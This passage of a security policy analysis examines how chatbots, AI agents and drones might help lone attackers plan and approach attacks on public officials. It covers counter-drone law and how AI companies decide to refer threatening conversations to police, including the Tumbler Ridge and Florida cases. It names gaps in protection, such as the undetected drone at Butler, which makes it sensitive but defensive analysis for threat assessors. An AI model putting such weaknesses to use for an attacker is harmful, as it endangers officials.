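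How far this applies in practice depends on how much research and planning an attack requires. Many officials below national level have public diaries, regular meetings and a known place of work, and a large minority of those who attacked public figures knew them personally. Almost anyone can finish a plan that takes two hours, so cutting it to half an hour would make little difference. A head of government takes far more work to reach, but the obstacle there is guards, and advice does not remove them. AI assistance probably has the most scope to help attackers whose targets fall between these cases, with some protection and less predictable routines.

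The additional planners would be people who used to give up after a day or two, which suggests weak motivation, poor concentration or both. Each would still have to find the nerve, get the means and turn up, so attacks would rise by much less than plans. Mental illness complicates this, because it can leave a person fully determined but unable to keep a plan organized. Software that keeps lists, tracks dates and breaks tasks into steps could partly make up for that. I would guess that this group is small, though it includes some of the people threat assessors already worry about most.

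Schuurman and colleagues thought that motivation fades unless a person considers the attack feasible. A chatbot that turns a fantasy into a tidy plan may persuade its user that the attack is feasible, even if the plan is poor. Someone with a poor plan can still arrive armed at a town hall, though he may be easier to stop.

A chatbot's mistakes, like its refusals, can help protect officials. Someone who relies on a wrong answer may turn up on the wrong day or give himself away.

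Threat assessors already need to change how they interpret detailed written plans. Such a plan used to be fairly good evidence that its author was organised enough to carry it out, but now a chatbot may have written most of it in an evening. It is still strong evidence of intent, but assessors should judge ability from what the person has done, such as whether he has kept appointments, finished things he started, or taken any step outside the house.

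### Finding out where an official lives

Information about a person should be considered separately, because it is the one kind of research that is nearly always specific to attacks on individuals. On 14 June 2025 a gunman attacked two Minnesota legislators at their homes. He killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House, and her husband, and wounded Senator John Hoffman and his wife. Investigators found notebooks that named more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address next to her name.

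Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that he needed AI to compile this. American officials' home addresses have long been easy to find, partly because public records contain them and businesses collect and resell them. Candidates in many places must also show that they live in the district they want to represent.

Lawmakers began to restrict the publication of officials' home addresses after an attack in 2020. A lawyer who had appeared before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, came to her door, killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. That year New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that others stop publishing their home addresses. Congress passed a similar law for federal judges in 2022. Neither law was written for state legislators. Within days of the Minnesota shootings, officials in several states took legislators'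 addresses off government websites.

Removing officials' private addresses from the internet keeps them from every tool at once. Training a chatbot not to give them out is also worth doing, but it has no effect on ordinary searches or on a model that someone runs at home. AI does make it less useful to remove an address from only one official page, because software can keep comparing old scraps of information from many places when a person might give up.

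Removing officials' addresses from the internet also means that someone looking for a judge's home has to ask a neighbour, a clerk or a former colleague, and people tend to remember and report such questions from strangers. The contractor at the Federal Aviation Administration came to notice partly because he had used a work computer to look up where senior officials lived. A privacy law could delay a stranger, but it will not stop a determined local man, who may have known for years which house is the councillor's.

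Keeping officials' home addresses private makes it harder for journalists and voters to check whether a representative lives in the district or whether a planning decision raised the value of her own street. A law can meet most of that need by having an election office verify residence and publish only the district. Such a law can do little to protect officials at offices, council chambers and public meetings, where attackers often find politicians and judges, and where officials have to be accessible to do their jobs.

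### Rating the two stages

AI has probably had little effect on attackers' research so far, because attackers seldom lacked information, and the information that matters most about an official is often public or known locally. I am moderately confident of this, but less so for officials whose homes and movements are hard to find. In those cases, software that gathers scattered facts would save an attacker the most effort, and good privacy laws would do the most to offset that help.

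The average effect on planning is also small, but it is larger for a minority of people who work alone, are set on violence and cannot organise themselves. Confidence here is low because nobody has measured how many such people there are or how much a chatbot helps them. A chatbot would mostly reduce the skill that planning requires. It would matter less for time and remove few steps, because the attacker still has to get a weapon and travel. It would reduce the number of witnesses only when the attacker would otherwise have asked someone for know-how, and if a company hosts the chatbot, its records may contain some of what those witnesses would have seen.

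## Judging the effect on acquisition and approach, including drones

After planning an attack, a person still has to obtain the means and get near the official. Advice helps much less with these steps than with planning. Drones raise a separate question because they can make the final approach in the attacker's place, and that is where guards do most of their work.

### What advice does not supply

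An attacker who uses a chatbot to look up prices or learn about a skill still has to pay for the equipment and practise the skill. Practice usually takes repeated trips to places where other people may notice. Many attackers already own a weapon, so a chatbot cannot shorten acquisition for them.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) apply this to terrorism in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which is mainly about how wars outside the great powers could contribute to catastrophe. They treat the expected harm from terrorism as the product of how often people attempt attacks, how often the attempts succeed and how much damage a successful one does. AI help with planning could increase both the number of attempts and their success rate, because a plotter can ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes without telling anyone. They expect it to have much less effect on the damage, since the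 plotter must still acquire materials, build something and get it into place unnoticed. They point out that instructions have circulated freely for decades without producing a surge of sophisticated attacks.

As Kempkey and colleagues recognise, that history is weaker evidence about chatbots than about books, because a book cannot answer questions. Their argument also fits large attacks better than attacks on officials. A man who wants to shoot a councillor need not build anything, and if he owns a gun he has already passed the barriers they describe. If he does not own one, in much of Europe he would need a licence, which brings him to the attention of the police, and in the United States a licensed dealer has to run a background check. A chatbot could explain the paperwork in either place, but somebody else would still decide whether he gets the gun.

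Kempkey and colleagues put their judgements on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use. They call it a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40% to 50%) that AI planning help will raise the rate of attempts or of successes in the near term. For more capable future systems, they call both increases "likely or probable" (55% to 75%). These figures give the probability that a rate will rise, but not the size of the increase, which could be tiny.

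The earlier invented example shows how these later barriers could reduce the effect of easier planning. In it, a tool that cut the work of planning raised the number of people with a finished plan from 30 to 55, out of 100 who wanted to attack an official. If half of the original 30 got the means, and half of those turned up, they would make 7.5 attempts. The extra 25 are people who used to give up after a day or two. If only one in five of them got the means, and one in five of those turned up, they would add one attempt. Finished plans would rise by 83% and attempts by 13%. The size of the gap depends on how much less determined the newcomers are, which nobody has measured.

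### Software that can buy things

Kempkey and colleagues worry more about agents, which could start to connect planning with execution. They point to laboratory systems that design experiments and run them with robotic equipment, and to agents that carry out parts of a computer intrusion with little human help. By chaining such tasks, an agent could cut weeks of work to hours and remove handoffs between specialists.

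They also think agents are least capable at getting something into place. Current agents cannot on their own get past purchase screening or the guards and locks around a protected building. They worry that these limits will weaken as people connect agents to shops, robots and other equipment. The evidence for this is a trend in what agents can do in laboratories and on computers, and they acknowledge a substantial gap between such demonstrations and use against people who are trying to stop it.

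The time an AI agent saves on shopping hardly matters for attacks on officials, because ordering something legal already takes only minutes. It could matter who sees the purchase, though. In the Ohio case, the buyer's mother saw the guns, and she would have seen them even if an agent had ordered them.

An agent that a company hosts might even make acquisition easier to notice. If the user had told the agent about his grievance before it placed the order, the company would have a record of both. If he used an open-weight model on his home computer instead, only the seller and the bank would have any record.

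Illegal purchases work differently, because the buyer needs a supplier willing to take a risk. Kempkey and colleagues recount the case of a French extremist who planned attacks around the 2016 European football championship and tried to buy weapons in Ukraine. The serviceman he approached told the security service, which let the purchase go ahead under its control and arrested him at the border. Much the same happened to the woman in Albany whose request for help reached an informant. An AI agent could send such requests to more people and faster, but every extra recipient is another person who might report the buyer.

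AI therefore seems to have a small effect on acquisition at present, and I have moderate confidence in that view. It removes hardly any steps, and the most important witnesses have been people who live with the buyer or people he asks for forbidden items. I would change this judgement if AI agents began to handle all of acquisition, including delivery away from home, because relatives would then no longer see things arrive.

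### What a machine changes at the approach

Guards and checkpoints work because an attacker with a gun or a knife has to come near the target. Guards may notice that he looks nervous or refuses to stop. He also risks death or prison, which matters to the many attackers who hope to get away. Being there also gives him a chance to change his mind. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, put down his crossbow when an officer told him to.

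Much of this protection depends on the attacker having to be present, and a machine sent from a distance removes that need. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) suggest that someone who uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun also avoids looking at the victim, and that this distance could make some people more willing to kill. Their evidence is mixed, since they note that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. But those operators kill under orders, often repeatedly, and a man who has hated one judge for years may react differently.

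Police can look for a person who is steering a drone by remote control, and he can turn back until the last moment. If software did the steering, the attacker would need less skill, could be elsewhere at the time, and might regret the decision too late to reverse it. One person could also send several autonomous drones, which is why Brundage and colleagues expected autonomy to increase the damage a single attacker could do.

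Autonomy would usually add steps to the earlier part of the path and would remove none. The attacker has to buy a drone, learn how it behaves and test it, which is more work than most gun attackers did to acquire their weapons. He must do this at or near home, where neighbours and relatives could notice all of it, and many people now find an unexplained drone alarming.

Some attackers would gain little from sending a drone in their place, because they want fame or want to die in the attack. A drone should appeal most to people who want to kill an official without being killed or caught. Such people exist, but nobody knows how common they are among those with a grievance.

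Technology could still matter most at the approach stage. In the invented example, 15 of the original planners and five of the newcomers got the means, but fewer than nine of those 20 turned up. If a machine completely removed the last obstacle, all 20 would act, which would more than double the number of attempts, whereas the planning tool added only one. Real machines remove much less of the obstacle, and an attempt with one may fail more often than a shooting at close range.

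### Three cases involving drones

On 4 August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. The explosions injured seven soldiers but not Maduro. The government blamed opposition politicians and neighbouring Colombia, which denied involvement. In 2022 a Venezuelan court convicted 17 people, including a former opposition legislator who had maintained his innocence. The government influences the courts, so the verdicts are poor evidence of who was responsible, but most accounts agree that a group with money and several members carried out the attack.

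On 7 November 2021, a drone attack damaged the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. He survived, but several of his guards were injured. Iraqi officials said that security forces had shot down two of three drones. Nobody claimed responsibility. Suspicion fell on Iran-backed militias, which denied involvement. Their political allies had just lost seats in an election.

Neither attack killed its target, but two cases are too few to show how often such attacks fail. In both, the attackers got a weapon close to a heavily guarded leader without walking past his guards. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that AI chose the target or steered the drones.

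The man who shot at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024 used a drone only to scout the area. He flew it near the rally that afternoon for about 11 minutes, according to GAO's *Secret Service* (2026), which found that the flight helped him choose his position. A report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security put the flight at more than eight minutes. According to FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report*, the inspector general concluded that the Secret Service never detected the drone and so missed an opportunity to prevent the attack. The agency's counter-drone system was not working at the time, and the operator, who had little training, was still trying to fix it.

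Otherwise, the pilot would probably have been interviewed. The agent in charge of counter-drone planning said he would have sent someone to ask the man, on a voluntary basis, why he was flying, according to a Senate committee's interim report quoted in The Post Millennial's *Secret Service agent called tech support for drone equipment*. The flight began at about 3:51 p.m. and the shooting at 6:11 p.m., which left more than two hours for that interview. The man might have given an innocent explanation and walked away, but agents would have known his face before he came back with a rifle.

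The drone gave the attacker useful information, but it also created a chance to detect him that a man on foot with a map would not have. Security missed that chance because nobody was in a position to see the drone. He still had to come to the site himself, and local officers noticed him there before he fired.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's final report (2025) found that Secret Service headquarters had denied or left unfulfilled at least ten requests for extra resources from Trump's protective team during the 2024 campaign, including requests for better counter-drone equipment. GAO reported that a drone had accidentally touched President Obama's motorcade in 2015, that another had flown over a Bernie Sanders rally in 2016, and that several seen at the 2021 inauguration had turned out to belong to the government. After the inauguration, the Secret Service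 changed one policy to settle who was in charge of countermeasures, but it wrote no policy on civilian drones until after Butler and did not record why.

GAO recommended that staff write down their reasons whenever they decide an incident requires no policy change, and the department agreed. Each earlier incident was harmless, and only a record of all of them would have shown that civilian drones kept turning up. The Secret Service has since changed how it handles requests for counter-drone operators, and the inspector general considers that recommendation met.

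### Armed groups and people acting alone

Drones have shortened the path for armed groups much more than for individuals. Kempkey and colleagues report five drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They attribute the spread of such methods largely to war zones, where people learn things that manuals don't teach, such as what goes wrong in practice and how to fit a new tool into existing habits. Ukraine reportedly sent experienced drone operators to a Syrian rebel group, though according to the same reports this help made only a modest difference.

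So far, human skill rather than AI has moved along these routes. By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let one person pick a target while a group of drones coordinated the strike among themselves. Kempkey and colleagues found no operational use of fully autonomous swarms, which would choose and attack targets with no human input. They think armed groups will likely acquire more of this technology eventually, but have only moderate confidence in that forecast.

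A governor or mayor in a region with such groups already faces a danger from drones that has little to do with grievance in the threat assessor's sense. The groups have money, a division of labour and the ability to fail and try again. Officials there need military or police protection, and the warning signs come from intelligence about the groups rather than from worried relatives.

Lone individuals have flown drones close to leaders, but the known flights were protests. In 2013 an activist landed one in front of Angela Merkel at a campaign event in Dresden, and in 2015 a man opposed to nuclear power landed one on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. Public reports contain no clear case of a lone attacker wounding an official with an armed drone. The alleged plot against the White House cage-fighting show in June involved a group.

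This absence is not very surprising where a person can buy or already owns a gun, because a drone attack requires him to learn and build more for a less certain result. That explanation is weaker where guns are hard to get, and it weakens as consumer drones improve. Brundage and colleagues observed that within a decade drones had gone from unstable and hard to fly to stabilising themselves. Ordinary product development lowered the skill a pilot needs, without any chatbot being involved.

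### The robot in the ministry

A 2018 study by Brundage and colleagues includes an invented incident report. An office-cleaning robot of the same make as a German ministry's own enters the building and behaves normally until it recognises the finance minister, then detonates a bomb that kills her. Investigators trace the robot to a shop where someone paid cash for it, and have no further leads. The story combines much of what frightens people about autonomous weapons, since the attacker is absent and unknown and no guard ever meets him.

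"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in 2018, offers its scenarios as illustrations of a range of plausible uses, not as definitive forecasts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of its authors, told reporters that the study had imagined the world of "the next five to 10 years", according to the Saudi Gazette. That period runs from 2023 to 2028, so it has about two years left.

Parts of the picture have come true. Drones armed with explosives had reached a president's parade within six months of publication, and groups with modest means now use them routinely. Software that recognises faces and navigates was already easy to obtain in 2018 and has improved a great deal since. But nobody is publicly known to have killed an official with a robot that selected its victim, and attackers of American officials have kept using guns. Attackers have not gained the anonymity either. Venezuela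 convicted 17 people within four years, whatever one thinks of the trials, and investigators identified the Butler gunman within hours.

The study's argument about who could attack has held up better than its story. It predicted that AI would let more people carry out familiar kinds of attack, and that defenders would lag because protection costs more than attack and covers only a few well-guarded places. The first prediction remains hard to test for lone attackers, but the second looks right for local officials, whose protection against drones depended until recently on whether a federal team was in town.

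I am moderately confident that AI and autonomous machines currently shorten the approach very little for a person acting alone in a country at peace. Remotely controlled drones have already shortened it for armed groups, and autonomy would probably shorten it further. I have low confidence about lone attackers over the next several years, because much depends on how quickly ordinary products replace skills that people now have to learn. I would raise my estimate sharply if police found an untrained person, working alone, close to attacking an official with a machine that steers itself.

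### Who may lawfully stop a drone

American law treats drones as aircraft, and until recently almost nobody was allowed to bring one down. Listening in on a drone's signals could break wiretap law, and disabling it could break the law against destroying aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security so that they could protect certain facilities and events. The defence and energy departments also have such powers, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

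State and local police had no equivalent. Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) describes years of legal uncertainty, in which the Justice Department would not clarify what they could do. If a drone hovered over a mayor's speech, police could look for the pilot, but they risked committing a federal crime if they used equipment to track or stop the drone.

The SAFER SKIES Act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law, gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies their own powers against credible drone threats. The White House's *Protecting America's Airspace* (2025) announced $250 million in grants alongside it. On 1 July 2026 the two federal departments issued a rule that sets the conditions, and it divides the work into two levels:

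- Detection and warning covers finding, identifying and tracking a drone, and warning its operator. Officers qualify by passing an online course, which is free.
- Mitigation covers taking control of a drone, disabling it or destroying it. Officers must attend a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama. They have to judge that a credible threat exists, and their response must be proportionate to it.

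Agencies may use only approved equipment to stop drones. A senior agency official must sign a plan for each operation, and officers who activate the equipment must notify the Federal Aviation Administration within five minutes, since other aircraft may be nearby. They must also report what happened, including any unintended consequences, within 48 hours. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) notes in an order that these powers lapse at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them.

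Butler suggests that the first level will do more for officials than the second. Protectors there had no way to learn that somebody was flying a drone or where he stood. If they had known, two officers could have walked over and spoken to him. A small police force could do this kind of ordinary threat assessment without bringing down a drone.

The new powers have reached very few places so far. By 1 July 2026, the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, about one in 400 of the roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies in the United States. Cities hosting World Cup matches had priority. Two weeks of residential training is a heavy burden for a department with eight officers, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at whether such burdens keep agencies out. A county judge or a state legislator is unlikely to benefit from the new powers for some years.

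Airspace limits are older and apply to everyone. Federal law bars private drones from flying around Washington, and the aviation authority declares temporary restrictions around large events. Pilots who ignore them risk penalties of up to $100,000, confiscation and criminal charges, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A ban gives police a reason to question any pilot they find inside the zone, though it does not physically stop an attacker.

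It also produces many false alarms. ASIS International reports that federal agencies recorded more than 600 incursions into restricted airspace around American World Cup venues by 20 June. The tournament had begun on 11 June in 11 host cities, so that is an average of more than five a day in each city. Very few of those pilots can have meant harm. An officer who treats every one as an attacker will soon exhaust the team, and one who has dealt with 50 careless hobbyists may not look closely at the next pilot.

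Manufacturers must also build in the feature that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, which is required on most drones that owners must register. Newer federal restrictions limit the import and marketing of foreign-made drones and parts. A second briefing from Holland & Knight (2026) describes these restrictions as a response to national security risks, by which the government mainly means spying and dependence on foreign suppliers. They may reduce the number of drones on sale, but they do little to distinguish attackers from other buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggested more direct measures, with manufacturers making their products harder to tamper with and sellers watching for suspicious purchases. This seemed practical in 2018 partly because one company held about 70% of the consumer market.

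The wireless industry has raised the most detailed objections to the new arrangements. Jamming a drone means transmitting a radio signal that can also disrupt other people's communications. In July the FCC authorised state and local agencies to use approved counter-drone systems nationwide for 180 days, and it waived parts of its own rules. CTIA, the trade association for mobile phone companies, asked it to reconsider. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes its objections. CTIA wants explicit protection against interference and proposes starting with a closely monitored pilot programme. It also argues that the FCC cannot lift the ban on interfering with licensed radio by itself, because Congress left that ban in place when it exempted local police from several other laws.

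On the legal point, the FCC argues that local agencies acting under a federal programme share some of the federal government's immunity. CTIA answers that, under the programme's own rule, those agencies act independently. A court may have to settle this, and until one does, a police force that jams a drone takes on some legal risk. The practical worry about phone service matters to protectors too, because people in a crowd need working phones in an emergency.

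Two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the 2018 federal law, partly because it let agencies intercept signals and seize drones without a warrant. Journalists and protesters use drones to film the police, often at the same public events where officials need protection. The 2026 rule forbids agencies to use their powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising their First Amendment rights to speech, a free press and protest, so an agency with a second reason could still act. For example, a police force could claim to be protecting a governor while it grounds the only camera drone over a demonstration against him. The rule requires every agency to report on all its operations twice a year, and publishing those reports with the sensitive details removed would let outsiders check how often this happens.

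## Deciding when a conversation should be reported

A company that hosts a chatbot may have a fuller record of a planned attack than any relative or colleague could give. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has had to decide whether to report such records at least twice in the past two years. It banned a Canadian user without telling the police, and eight months later she killed eight people. In the other case, it reported a man in Florida to the FBI, and deputies arrested him before he had attacked anyone. Neither case involved a public official, but OpenAI follows the same procedure whoever the target is.

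### From the automatic flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's side of the procedure, up to the point where it contacts the police. In order, the steps are:

1. Software scans conversations and account behaviour for signs of a rule violation. It includes classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "not a threat".
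2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act against the account or pass the case on.
3. OpenAI closes the account if the violation is serious enough. It also tries to close the user's other accounts and to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff judge the risk against set criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI makes a referral.
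5. The police identify the person, compare the chats with other evidence, and decide whether to visit, seek medical help or make an arrest.

Banning a user and reporting him are separate decisions. A ban takes away the chatbot but leaves him with his grievance and any weapons he owns. The company also stops seeing what he writes, so banning him without reporting him may leave no one monitoring him.

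Once the police have a referral, they often need more than the company sent. OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena or similar order before it hands over account details, and a warrant before it hands over conversations, unless it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Police outside the United States may have to go through diplomatic channels. On request, the company will preserve a user's data for 90 days and then for another 90, but otherwise it may delete the records in the normal course of business. A threat assessment team that learns its subject has been confiding in ChatGPT should therefore ask OpenAI to preserve the data before working on a warrant.

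Few police forces seem to use the emergency route. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, and 146 requests for the content of conversations. In the previous six months, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Given the size of the Capitol Police caseload alone, either very few threat cases qualify as emergencies or assessors rarely think to ask.

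### What the companies publish about their thresholds

OpenAI's threshold for reporting a conversation requires the risk to be both credible and imminent. Under its published criteria, a conversation can now meet that threshold even if the user never states the target, means and timing of an attack. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes a different policy for suicidal users, whom OpenAI directs to crisis lines and, to respect their privacy, does not refer to the police. This is a problem for people who protect officials, because some attackers want to die and may first write about harming themselves.

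Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes less about violence. Its policy on government requests allows it to disclose data when it believes an emergency may result in imminent physical harm or death. The policy does not cover what its reviewers look for or when they would contact the police without being asked. Its usage policy names child sexual abuse material as something it will report to the authorities, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party summary. Google and Meta have long had similar emergency exceptions in their policies on government requests, which they first wrote for email and social media.

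The published numbers do not show how often any company makes a referral over violence. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so it can't be used to estimate how many users talked about killing someone. OpenAI reports 126,597 submissions to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the same six months, but gives no figure for violence.

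Reports of child abuse material differ from reports of planned attacks because the material is itself illegal and American law requires companies to report it when they find it. A reviewer needs only to recognise it. To report a planned attack, a reviewer has to predict what a person will do, and most of what that person has typed is lawful. A company could still publish how many accounts it flagged for violence, how many of those a person reviewed, how many it referred to the police and what the police found. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it refers ten people a year or ten thousand.

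### The account OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school and killed an educational assistant, five pupils aged 12 and 13, and finally herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes these events.

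OpenAI's software had flagged the suspected Canadian shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed it after a human review. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Staff debated whether to call the Canadian police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

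The chats are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how credible the danger looked in June. The attack was still eight months away and not imminent in any ordinary sense. But among mass shooters whose planning researchers could date, the average planning time was 303 days, so a company that waits for the final week would wait through about 98% of it. Imminence is a sensible test for an officer deciding whether to break down a door, but a poor one for deciding whether somebody should go and talk to a teenager.

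Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited once, found nothing they could act on and closed the file. The aviation contractor emailed his threat to the White House eleven weeks after agents had visited him. But a referral would have given local people eight months to compare the chats with whatever they already knew about her.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. O'Leary also wrote in the letter that the company had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the change came before the attack. A company that lowers its threshold for reporting should apply the new one to accounts it has already banned for violence, starting with the most recent.

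Hindsight makes the June decision look worse than it may have seemed at the time. Mother Jones recounts another case, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which a Texas teenager spent hours with ChatGPT imagining an attack on his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, much as in the Canadian case, and the company knows of no violence by him since. That does not make the decision a good one, because the next such teenager might act, but it shows why reviewers cannot learn from outcomes in a handful of cases.

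### The account OpenAI reported

In the Florida case, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County started writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a girlfriend who had just left him after six months. His messages moved from jealousy to plans to kidnap, rape and kill her, and then to kill himself. He wrote that he would do it by the end of the month.

In May, OpenAI sent the FBI two months of a man's ChatGPT messages as an emergency disclosure, and the FBI passed them to the county sheriff's office. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts that handover about six days before his arrest. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* quotes the Palm Beach Post, which reported that the deputy who read the messages saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning in them rather than just outbursts.

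Officers then checked that the young woman was safe, according to a USA Today report recounted in 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). She had blocked him repeatedly, but he kept contacting her from new numbers, and she had saved the messages. Detectives matched them to the chat logs and found details that pointed to him alone, according to court records described in Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026). She had not gone to the police herself. Lopez's *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she was afraid, but hoped he would stop and still had feelings for him.

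He pleaded guilty in August to stalking, written threats and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld a formal conviction, with the woman's agreement, and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. He must also have a mental health evaluation, attend a programme for abusive partners and own no weapons. These conditions look much like what a threat assessment team would want for him, but a court can enforce them.

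No one can know whether he would have killed her. His lawyer called it a mental health episode and said he owned no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he had bought weapons and had sent the woman pictures of some. People exaggerate to chatbots as they do to friends. The saved messages proved what the chats could not, that he was already acting against her, and prosecutors could base charges on them. If he had typed the same plan but contacted nobody, he would have been much harder to prosecute, though officers could still have visited him.

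The deputy received only the user's side of the conversation. An assessor would want the chatbot's replies as well, because a reply the user took to heart may suggest how to reach him. It is unclear when OpenAI's software first flagged the man. If it was in March, the review took far too long. If it was in May, the filter missed two months of increasingly violent messages or judged them too mild.

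Companies still rarely initiate reports, though this was not the only case. Lopez mentions a June tip from OpenAI to the FBI about a man in Brazil who was planning to kill his eight-year-old son. Police there arrested him in time.

### Lawsuits, a criminal investigation and what OpenAI changed

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed dozens of suits in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. They say the company was negligent because it did not report the shooter's chats. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that they belong in British Columbia because the case depends on local matters, including policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

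Three days after reports of those motions, the province sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. It alleges, based on whistleblowers' accounts to the Wall Street Journal, that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province's attorney general also says OpenAI has refused to share that history. The whole argument depends on it, and if a court obtains it, people outside the company could see for the first time what a borderline case looks like.

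Florida went further in April, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. State law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as responsible for it. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes him as saying that a person in ChatGPT's position would face murder charges. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Holding a company criminally responsible for its software's replies would be a large step, and the more useful product of the investigation may be its subpoena for every policy and training document since March 2024 on user threats and on reporting to the police, with the dates of each change.

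Uthmeier also brought a civil suit on 1 June. In late September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). A halt on new models would not by itself change how anyone reviews conversations with the existing ones. The widow of a man killed at the university addresses reporting more directly in her federal suit, arguing that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police may need to investigate (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

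In its letter to the Canadian minister, OpenAI said it had made or would make several changes. Besides the looser criteria and the outside experts, it promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automatic filters. The Logic reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort" to those affected and wants federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The province alleges in its suit that promised reforms were never made, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No outside body has published a review of either account.

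All of these suits penalise companies for not reporting. A company that faces large damages for one missed attacker, and little for an unnecessary police visit, has a strong reason to refer more people than it should.

### A million false alarms

These numbers are invented to show the scale of the problem. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack on someone. Suppose also that the company's filter catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is probably better than any real filter would do.

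If a billion people use an assistant and 100 of them are planning an attack, a filter that catches 99 of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag about a million people. Only about one flagged person in 10,000 will be a planner. A billion users is plausible, since OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million.

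The company could not send a million names to the police, so it has to narrow the list. Suppose a first human review keeps 90% of the planners and dismisses 99% of the harmless people. Suppose a deeper investigation then keeps 90% of the remaining planners and dismisses 98% of the remaining harmless people.

| After this step | Planners left | Harmless people left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
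| Automatic filter | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| First human review | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Deeper investigation | 80 | 200 | 2 in 7 |

The police would receive about 280 names, including 80 of the 100 people planning attacks. That list would be manageable and far better than those threat assessors usually get. The other 20 planners would go unreported, 19 of them because a person reviewed the case and judged it harmless.

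A company could also staff the first review. At five minutes each, a million cases would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 45 full-time reviewers for a year. If the filter flagged a million cases every month, the company would need about 540 reviewers.

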